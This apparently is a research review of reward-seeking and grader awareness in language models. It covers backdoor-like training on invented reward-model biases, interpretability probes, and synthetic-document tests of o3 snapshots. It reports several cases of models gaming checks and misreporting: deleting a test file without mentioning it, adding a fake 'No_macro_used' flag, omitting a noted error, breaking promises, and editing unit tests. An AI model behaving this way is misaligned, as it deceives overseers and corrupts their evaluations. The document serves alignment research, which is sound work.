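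Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this ratio always increases when two strategies share the highest reward and start with different probabilities, and that every strategy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. This can take a long time. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and earns 0.8, while a hack always works and earns 1. If the two are equally common at the start, the hack wins. If the hack is rare enough, the model learns honest work first, and the hack takes over only after much more training.

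The equations don't depend on what the strategies are, so the strategy earning 0.8 could equally be a bundle that fails on a fifth of the tasks, and the one earning 1 could be a reward-seeker that handles them all. Varied graders matter because they create that difference in reward. If the difference is small and the run ends early, the starting mixture may still determine the result. Chance also has an effect, because real training estimates the update from a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point sometimes ended with different strategies because of what the model happened to try first.

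Geodesic's model has only one task, so it can't represent transfer, which is central to *Physics of RL*. The two models are compatible, since *Physics of RL* describes how diversity can give a general motive higher reward than habits, and Geodesic's model describes what happens when neither has an advantage.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on small language models, fine-tuning one with a billion parameters to imitate two characters answering the same multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt had the label A and refused when it had the label B, while "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell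 from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

A larger version had six labels and twenty characters, each of which answered on a different set of three labels. After training on A, D and F, the model settled on the one character that answered on all three, and refused everything labelled B, C or E. Training favored covering all the training tasks, but gave no advantage for answering on other labels. None of the twenty characters answered on all six labels. Such a character would have scored as well as the winner in training, and by the researchers' theorem, the more common of the two would have pulled ahead. The experiment starts from characters already built into the model, so it can't show whether ordinary training produces such distinct ones.

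### When graders arrive in stages

Both toy models train on everything at once, but developers often train in stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training order affected small agents that moved through mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others switched to a new goal halfway. The researchers then gave each of 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

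The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents also kept some preferences from the first stage after the second. For example, an agent that had learned to seek red crosses and then black rings still placed some value on features of the first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it less interested in the new one.

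If language models behave similarly, the order of graders could make a general motive more or less likely to form. A model that learned to satisfy checkers in general during its first stage might apply this to every later grader and have little need for new habits. But a narrow habit, such as writing long answers, could equally satisfy both an early reward model and a later rubric, and so prevent a general motive from forming. These agents learned from images and had no concept of reward, so the study is evidence that preferences build on one another, but it doesn't indicate which of these outcomes is more likely.

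### One concept and fifty-two biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model a general concept of what its grader rewards. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents that described these biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the five they had held back.

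The simplest explanation for this result is that the model learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and took the details from the documents. Forty-seven separate habits would not produce it, because putting chocolate in recipes doesn't by itself teach a model how to write code or poetry. On this explanation, the goal is short and the complexity is in the model's beliefs. A less interesting explanation is that reading about a behaviour so often made the model more likely to produce it, and the later training made odd behaviour more likely in general.

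Evidence from inside the model favours a general concept. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what had caused its behaviour, and three discovered its objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained in this way and found features for reward-model biases that were active at the marker opening the assistant's turn, even in conversations on unrelated subjects. If the model had learned only separate habits, there would be no obvious reason for these features to be active before the subject of the answer came up.

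However, the documents supplied most of the concept. They had already grouped 52 unrelated behaviours as things that reward models overrate, so the later training only had to attach a motive to that group. All 52 also involved the same kind of grader. A model trained on tests, rubrics and human ratings gets no such list and would have to work out for itself that these have something in common, though what it read about exams and reviews in pretraining may help. An experiment closer to ordinary training would leave out the documents, reward the model through several different graders, and then introduce a new kind of grader to see whether the model tries to find out what that grader rewards.

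## How trained models represent being graded

Models that write the same answers can still differ internally, so researchers also look inside a model to see whether it has one concept of being graded. The most detailed such study is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on how the company tested those models. The study examines grader awareness, a model's internal representation that something will score its output, whether or not the model mentions it.

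### Tools for reading and changing activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts.

A linear probe measures how far an activation points in a particular direction. To find a direction for being graded, researchers can run the model on a prompt that mentions a grader and on a similar prompt that doesn't, and subtract one activation from the other:

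v = h(grader) − h(no grader)

Researchers can then score any new activation h by the cosine of the angle between h − h̄ and v, where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also fit a probe to labelled examples.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a way of dividing a fitted probe's average prediction loss into three parts:

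loss = uncertainty about the label − information in the activation + the probe's own error

A yes-or-no label that is equally likely to be either has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the activation carries 0.8 bits of information about the label and the probe's error adds 0.3 bits, the loss is 0.5 bits. A perfect probe has the same loss on an activation that carries only 0.5 bits. Even when information is certainly present, the model may not use it.

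A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Nearly all the weights are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's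 general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a stronger reason for caution. It describes training an NLA for a small model, starting from deliberately false descriptions of texts. Although 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variation in the activations, almost as much as a normally trained NLA (70%). The model was much smaller than Claude, and the normally trained NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful explanation. Repeated references to a grader are therefore better evidence than a single statement about what the grader checks.

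The fourth tool, steering, changes an activation instead of reading it. Researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activation, or subtract one, while the model is writing and see whether its behaviour changes. This can show that a representation affects behaviour, which reading activations can't do.

### Grader awareness in coding tasks

Anthropic divided its coding environments into those with a high and a low risk that the model would exploit a model-based grader. From each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens in the model's own text, ran an NLA on their activations and checked the explanations for references to grading. A Claude model then read those explanations in context and judged whether the transcript showed unspoken grader awareness. It classified the awareness as nominal if the model only represented that a grader existed, or exploitative if the model was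 considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model hardly ever mentioned it in its text. Probe results were similar: activations pointed more strongly in grader-related directions in high-risk environments and, within those environments, more strongly in the transcripts that the NLA had flagged than in the rest.

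How much a sample of 50 tokens can detect depends on how often the model thinks about a grader. If a fraction q of tokens would reveal it, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

This is over 99% if q is 10%, about 40% if q is 1%, and 5% if q is 0.1%. False readings also add up, so the second check is important. An NLA that wrongly mentioned a grader at one token in 500 would do so in about 10% of the samples. The measured rates are therefore more useful for comparing environments than for estimating how many transcripts contain any thought of a grader.

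In the high-risk environments, awareness increased during training, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that weren't in the task. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer than the NLA did. Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released, and isn't confident that the final model developed the same way.

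### What changes when researchers suppress it

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from three directions: one for writing code that something will grade, one for exploiting an LLM judge, and one for using a style that exploits one. The steering was weak enough to leave the quality of the writing almost unchanged. For comparison, Anthropic also used a direction taken from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

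When steered against grader awareness, the model less often told users that minor decisions were judgment calls, drew their attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour, which came from model-based graders, also fell, most of all with the most specific of the three steering directions. The content of the solutions seemed mostly unaffected, though the researchers didn't measure this. They also saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

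So the effects were real but mostly superficial, and it isn't obvious that the lost habits were worth having. The experiment also doesn't establish whether strong grader awareness makes a model behave worse. Anthropic did not test this directly by steering the model towards grader awareness and checking whether it cheated more.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. In another experiment, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's messages and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also trigger the habits. This fits a mixture of the two possibilities in the previous section, in which some of the behaviour depends on a representation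 of the grader and some is habit that familiar prompts trigger without it.

### The failed search for a feature

Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and couldn't. The researchers suggest that the dictionary had no suitable feature, or that their method of interpreting features missed it. They think both problems are probably related to grader awareness being "a complex, compositional concept".

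Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described a similar failure two months earlier. The model was told to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. NLA explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this". A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for graders. They were inclined to trust the NLA and suspected that the autoencoder was too small.

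Another case suggests that a model may have a concept even when a sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit invented biases of reward models. They trained a new sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the documents describing the biases. It had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. An NLA trained on the same sort of text did reveal that idea, and sometimes named the fictional study said to have discovered the biases.

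Suppose Anthropic is nevertheless right that the concept is compound. This need not make it expensive to point to. In the simplest case, being graded is the sum of three features:

v = f(assessment) + f(judge) + f(this answer)

Representing this takes three entries in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. But the three features sum to a single direction, which a later layer can read as easily as any one of them.

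A plain sum, however, doesn't record who is grading whom. "A teacher grades a pupil's program" has nearly the same ingredients as "a checker grades the model's program", but only the second should activate a motive to score well. The network has to compute this relation somewhere, which may take many more parameters. Once the result is stored along one direction, pointing to it takes few parameters. If the model needs to understand such relations anyway, the parameters that compute them don't add to the complexity of reward as a goal.

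The failed searches are therefore weak evidence about how many bits the concept takes. They fit the earlier description of a verdict as three concepts totaling 60 bits better than they fit a single ready-made concept of 20 bits, but limitations of the autoencoders would explain them equally well. The increase in awareness during training is also ambiguous, because the model may have developed a simpler representation of graders or used the same compound one more often.

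### One direction or several?

The contrasting prompts could in principle help show whether the model has one concept of grading. Anthropic's baseline prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:". Other versions placed the assistant in a training episode where its code would be graded for correctness, for style, or for style by an LLM judge. Another had the assistant using a style that exploits an LLM judge. Subtracting the baseline from each of these versions gives a separate direction.

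But any two prompts that produce different activations give a direction, including the two about the train. So finding a direction isn't evidence that the model has a single native concept for it. The direction contains everything that differs between the prompts, such as being in training, being graded, style, judges and sentence length.

Similarity between the directions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose each ingredient adds a vector of equal length at right angles to the others. If the model has a shared concept of grading, the correctness direction is the sum of "training", "grading" and "correctness", and the style direction is the sum of "training", "grading" and "style". They share two of three ingredients, so their cosine is 0.67. If the model instead represents grading for correctness and grading for style as unrelated, the cosine is still 0.50, because both prompts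 mention training.

A better comparison would first subtract the direction for merely being in a training episode. Under the same assumptions, the cosines would then be:

| Directions compared | Shared concept of grading | Separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and style | 0.50 | 0 |
| Style and style with an LLM judge | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Correctness and style with an LLM judge | 0.41 | 0 |

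The two style directions are similar whether or not there is a shared concept, so comparing them gives little evidence. Comparing correctness with style is more informative, though some similarity could come from the word "graded" appearing in both prompts. The evidence would be more convincing if the similarity remained when one prompt mentioned hidden tests and the other a customer's opinion, with no words about grading in common. Anthropic measured how closely transcripts align with the directions but didn't compare the directions with one another, so its results don't show which of the two columns is right.

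The steering results weakly suggest that the directions aren't interchangeable, since the most specific one reduced the reward most. A model with separate concepts for different graders might behave this way. But the direction for a style that exploits a judge may also contain a good deal of style in general, and subtracting that could suppress stylistic habits without affecting any concept of a grader. The train sentences can't rule this out. A direction for writing code in an elaborate style, with no judge involved, would be a better control.

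The difference in awareness between environments is also not strong evidence for separate concepts. Awareness is highest in environments where a model judges behaviour. If the model always used one concept of "whatever scores this", we might expect about as much awareness on the other coding tasks. But a model with a general concept may have little reason to use it where ordinary good work already scores well.

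The tools also don't always agree with one another. Anthropic tested a related concept, a model's awareness that someone is evaluating it, and found that a probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgments based on NLA explanations. The two methods agreed better on grader awareness in Mythos 5, but that comparison used averages, so it doesn't establish that they detect the same thing in each transcript.

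### The same vocabulary on other tasks

References to graders also appear in models' activations on very different tasks. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to true. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations described the variable as a signal to potential checkers and included speculation about which file restrictions the grader would look at. Like the explanations for the deleted test, these are about what a grader will check, so they fit a concept of the grader's verdict better than a concept of the stored reward. Anthropic called such cases rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

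Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes how an AI investigator with access to an NLA searched transcripts that monitoring systems had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The first category in the resulting list is tasks that the model represented as graded evaluations. In one, Opus 5 was checking expense claims and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, while the NLA explanations included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final output gave the double-counted total without the note. Neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader.

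Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an example from a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The model behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to rely on other people and a therapist. The NLA nevertheless described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example", among other things.

These examples suggest a concept that extends well beyond coding tests. However, their shared vocabulary may come partly from the NLA, which has to put every activation into words and may use "grader" for several different internal states. The investigators also chose unusual transcripts, so the examples can't show how common such states are.

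There are more systematic figures for spoken awareness. Anthropic had a Claude model search Mythos 5.1's training transcripts for reasoning about a grader or reward, ignoring cases where the prompt had mentioned one. Most of the long agentic coding episodes already contained such reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant after that. In environments for alignment and for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think the model was exploiting the grader in most of the flagged cases.

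The flat rate contrasts with the rise in Mythos 5, but the two studies used different models, environments and measures, and a rate that starts high has less room to grow. The high starting rate means that the model could already form and use a concept of its grader before this stage of reinforcement learning began, so the stage didn't have to build one from nothing. The concept could have come from pretraining text, earlier stages of training, or both.

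### Representations of reward itself

A model can also represent reward more directly when the prompt describes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation of the activation at the token where the formula ended and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation and steered the model at that token with the difference between the two. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, but the result is evidence that the activation carried the formula's meaning and affected the choice of number. Experiments that edit a model's beliefs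 about its grader test the link between represented reward and behaviour more thoroughly.

Other work finds that a model's internal states can predict reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses linear regression on these states to predict the average reward a verifier would give the model's possible answers to a prompt. The method never uses an answer's reward as the target for a prediction from that same answer's internal states, which rules out an obvious way of cheating. Across several models and subjects, this simple probe was about as accurate as a critic, a separate network trained for the purpose, and often more accurate. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related methods, including one that reads a score from the last token of an answer and uses it to guide reinforcement learning.

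This does not show that the models have a simple concept of stored reward. When a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the chance of being right. Similarly, a student's sense of how hard an exam question is predicts the mark, even if the student isn't thinking about marks.

Faulty graders could help show whether a probe tracks a model's confidence in its work or its expectation about the verdict. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 90% of the time, but an error in the tests makes them reject all its programs, so its expected reward is 0. Researchers could fit a probe on problems with sound tests and then apply it to this one. A prediction near 0.9 would suggest that the probe tracks confidence in the work, while one near 0 would suggest that it tracks the expected verdict. The model would need some way of knowing about the error, because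 otherwise even a model that cared only about the verdict would expect to pass.

A similar experiment could test for a concept that covers many graders. Researchers would fit the probe on tasks with automatic tests, then try it on answers scored by rubrics or people, choosing cases where the grader's known biases favour a worse answer. If the probe still predicted the scores, the model would probably have a shared representation of how well an answer will score with any grader. If it predicted the quality of the answers instead, the shared representation would be of quality, and the model might still represent each grader separately.

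## Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

A model can represent its grader without that representation affecting its behaviour. Researchers can test for an effect by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and seeing whether its answers change. Højmark and colleagues did this with several models, including unreleased versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

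Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. All the documents are written as if some false claim were true, and after training the model tends to act as if it were. Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested.

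One set of documents describes a world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants explicit for-loops. A second set swaps the two styles. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, using about 9,200 documents per copy. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following what the grader rewards rather than what leadership wants.

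The study also used two other style choices, which were single or double quotation marks and whether code catches errors or simply fails. None of the three affects whether a program is correct. The parties were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, the worldwide community of programmers who use AI models, and a fictional body of EU law, included as a control that should matter little.

Højmark and colleagues first taught models one party's preference at a time. This couldn't identify the party a model had learned to please, because behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a test model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was taught only that EU law requires comprehensions. It wrote comprehensions, reasoning that leadership must want to comply with EU law. A model that cares only about its users could likewise appear to be trying to please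 graders, because it might reasonably guess that users like whatever graders reward. The researchers call this "belief transfer". Documents that give the other party the opposite preference prevent the model from making this inference.

### The log-odds gap

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of answers with feature f after a copy has learned that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers its opposite. The measure is

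Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Log-odds are useful because a style that already appears in 95% of answers has little room to become more common. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about five, as does going from 50% to 84%, so the two changes count equally. The researchers also smooth the rates slightly, since a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the logit infinite.

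The gap measures relative influence. Suppose that the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g towards whatever it favours, and the other party's preference shifts them by d. With b as the starting log-odds, the first copy is at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d, so

Δ_f = 2(g − d)

A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or weighs them equally. A growing gap could mean that the grader has gained influence or the other party has lost some.

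### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when the preferences were reversed.

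On three other sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions still gave the right result, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version, not to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and its training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing version also learned its loyalty least well. When asked directly whom it optimised for, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own parties 99% and 94% of the time. Compared with the original model, its gaps still moved towards users on all four sets of tasks.

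This explanation is plausible, so a positive gap alone is weak evidence that a model mainly aims to satisfy its grader. Changes between versions of the same model are more reliable evidence, because any bias in the documents affects both versions.

The finetuning seems to have changed more than beliefs. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the three versions acted for their own party about 70% of the time before training on the documents and between 37% and 46% afterwards, though each still clearly favoured its own party over the others.

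### Four snapshots of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew against each of the other three parties. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger in the latest snapshot than in the earliest.

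| Tasks | Grader v. users | Grader v. leadership | Grader v. EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| All 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the ethical dilemmas and the agentic exercises are mixed, and the researchers don't know why. The other ten sets put the coding task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report when an honest one would be costly. Of their 30 comparisons with the grader, 20 had a probability above 0.95.

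The increase may occur because later snapshots remember the documents better. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on those ten sets, the rate of mentioning the documents rose from about 1% for the earliest snapshot to 11% for the latest. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest snapshot's answers on any of the ten sets, so the check uses few examples.

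When the snapshots mentioned the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preferences and hardly ever anyone else's. This makes it unlikely that the gap grew because the other parties lost influence, since they seem to have had little to begin with. It also weakens the claim that the model chose its grader over its developer, because in many cases it may have recalled only the grader's preferences. A model that spontaneously recalls what graders like and acts on it still fits the definition of a reward-seeker, but it may not have recognised any conflict with what its developer wanted.

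Programming might simply be more closely associated with graders than with executives or European law. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but they haven't yet run this test.

### Breaking a promise

The same method can measure honesty. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, their preferences are reversed. The test is a coding task that requires a particular file-editing tool. To get permission to use the tool, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it.

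| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the beliefs roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

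The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before training on any of the documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not teach it to lie, while those about a grader that rewards honesty largely stopped it from lying. The model may have already assumed that graders reward finishing the task, or it may have finished tasks out of habit until something gave it a reason to stop. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the starting rate. The researchers suspect this happened because the documents discussed honesty so much that it became more salient.

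In one transcript the researchers selected, the late snapshot does consider both leadership and the grader. It recalls that leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure, reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished program, and then makes the promise intending to break it.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

Redwood Research had separately trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded only passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the shift in the grader's favour, averaged over the three other parties, was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

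Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi, which agrees with the measurement. The documents may also have suited Kimi badly, because they describe OpenAI's grader and leadership. Kimi's results on the promise task were weaker still, with some gaps near zero or negative.

These results bear on whether training produces one general concept or a bundle of habits. Unit tests don't measure whether code uses comprehensions, and the documents never mention editing test files. A mere habit of editing those files would not make a model more responsive to a grader's taste in style. Training with one kind of grader seems to have strengthened a motive that extends to another kind, as Højmark and colleagues also conclude. The two kinds of grader are fairly similar, since both score Python code, and nobody has tested whether the motive would also affect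 how a model writes a condolence letter.

### How deep the beliefs go

The method assumes that models really believe the documents. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a reason for caution. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks.

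Next, Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which taught the model to hack. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, and that describing hacking as acceptable in the training prompt prevents this. The prompt worked here too, but training on the documents didn't. Across training runs, models that had trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

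Højmark and colleagues' results on style seem fairly safe from this problem, because the belief that a grader likes double quotation marks is new and conflicts with very little that a model already believes. Their honesty experiment is more vulnerable, because in one of its two worlds OpenAI's leadership wants tasks finished at all costs, contrary to what a model would normally expect. However, they measured behaviour straight after training on the documents, whereas Jose and Stastny's documents failed to control the effects of further training.

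### Which kind of reward the study tested

The grader in the documents is an automated system that scores code and favours particular features. The study is therefore evidence about the grader's verdict, but it doesn't show whether the models were aiming for the verdict itself or for something it leads to. One document, the script of a fictional code review, says that using comprehensions contributes to "the overall reward signal". A model aiming for a good verdict, a high stored reward or a favourable weight update would have the same reason to write comprehensions.

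The study doesn't test whether a model seeks a rater's approval either. Its users are a worldwide community whose preferences show up in surveys and in the code they accept, and nothing in the documents connects their opinions with the reward. A model that wanted the approval of the people who rate its answers could ignore this community as easily as a model that wanted a test suite's verdict could. The reward also comes from a single grader, with no weights or penalties, so the results can't show how a model handles a composite reward in which the tests favour one answer and a reward model favours another.

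Højmark and colleagues argue that the grader, the user and the developer are "natural abstractions", concepts that any capable model has good reason to form. They describe the grader as what assigns the model's reward, which is clear when one test suite does all the scoring. In a run with 21 environments, different graders score different tasks, and what assigns the reward might be a grader, the formula that combines several graders, or the software that applies the formula. A model may have a natural concept of whatever scores its answer and take the documents to be about one example of it. Or it may have a natural concept only of code checkers. Either would produce the results on Python tasks.

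The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know how closely the concepts in their documents must match the model's own. A severe mismatch could produce changes in behaviour that are only noise. They speculate that larger models will be easier to match because their representations are more general, but that heavy reinforcement learning could give models concepts that ordinary documents express badly. A mismatch would make negative results especially hard to interpret, because a model that pursued a high stored reward but didn't connect it with "OpenAI's code graders" would seem indifferent to reward.

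### When the prompt names the grader

The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which gives some further evidence about the concept. Both the early and late snapshots of o3 leaned towards the grader that the prompt described, but the late one didn't do so consistently more than the early one. Results for gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training, were less stable. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and 19 over leadership. When the researchers added a short label naming the task "subtle_bug", the figures fell to −5 and −9.

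In one transcript, gpt-5.5 considers whether the stated preference is a trap to see if it would choose grading over OpenAI. A model that reasons this way may side against the grader in the prompt because it expects the real grader, whoever scores the test, to reward that choice. This behaviour fits the role description "whatever scores this" much better than loyalty to a named grader. Clear cases were rare in the o3 snapshots, however, and more often the reasoning was too long and exploratory to explain the final choice.

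Højmark and colleagues think that such reasoning explains why the prompt-based results don't rise during training. The late snapshot was also generally worse at following instructions, which would make it respond less to anything in a prompt. Both explanations are reasonable. But they trust the document method partly because it shows the increase they expected, so the disagreement between the methods should reduce confidence in that increase at least a little.

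### The words models use for it

Reasoning traces are another way to find out what a model takes its reward to be. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined traces from the same stretch of o3's training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, similar to a tabletop game player using knowledge that their character doesn't have. A model can metagame without seeking reward, since it can think about a grader and then disregard it.

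Metagaming became more common over the run, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model suspects that its alignment is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. So the model was thinking more often about how its work would be scored or checked, even when it didn't suspect an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming increased steadily in a task about falsifying logs while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

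Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In one trace, its stated goal changed from maximising the "final reward" to producing whichever answers would come out as "CORRECT", and then to "we only care about grade for this conversation". As training went on, the model also used less obvious words, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", more often to refer to oversight outside the story. The researchers found these words only after extensive manual reading.

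This is some evidence against a precise concept of the stored reward. People also use "grade" and "score" interchangeably when the difference doesn't matter, and it didn't matter in most of the model's training. The traces fit the vague goal of "doing well on this", or a single concept with many names. They fit a separate concept for each grader less well, because we would then expect different words for different types of task. But word choice is weak evidence about an internal concept, especially in traces that have drifted from ordinary English.

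The model also made detailed guesses about particular graders. In the log task, it considered whether another language model would judge how believable its answer was, or whether the answer would be scored on keywords. On an impossible coding task, it thought about what hidden tests might check. A model with a short, general goal would behave this way if its beliefs included the details of each grader, but so would a model that had learned, separately for each kind of task, to think about that kind of grader.

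Incentives in the prompt affected the reasoning too. In one test, the model learned from the prompt that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its awareness of being evaluated rose during training. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, this awareness did not rise.

A comment in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters* describes models finding elaborate interpretations in which the developers wanted the misaligned action. This resembles the helpful assistant with distorted beliefs about what users want. The contrastive method can partly separate such a model from a reward-seeker, because its documents state that the developers want the opposite of what the grader rewards. A model that really aims to please its developers should then do what they want, if it remembers the documents.

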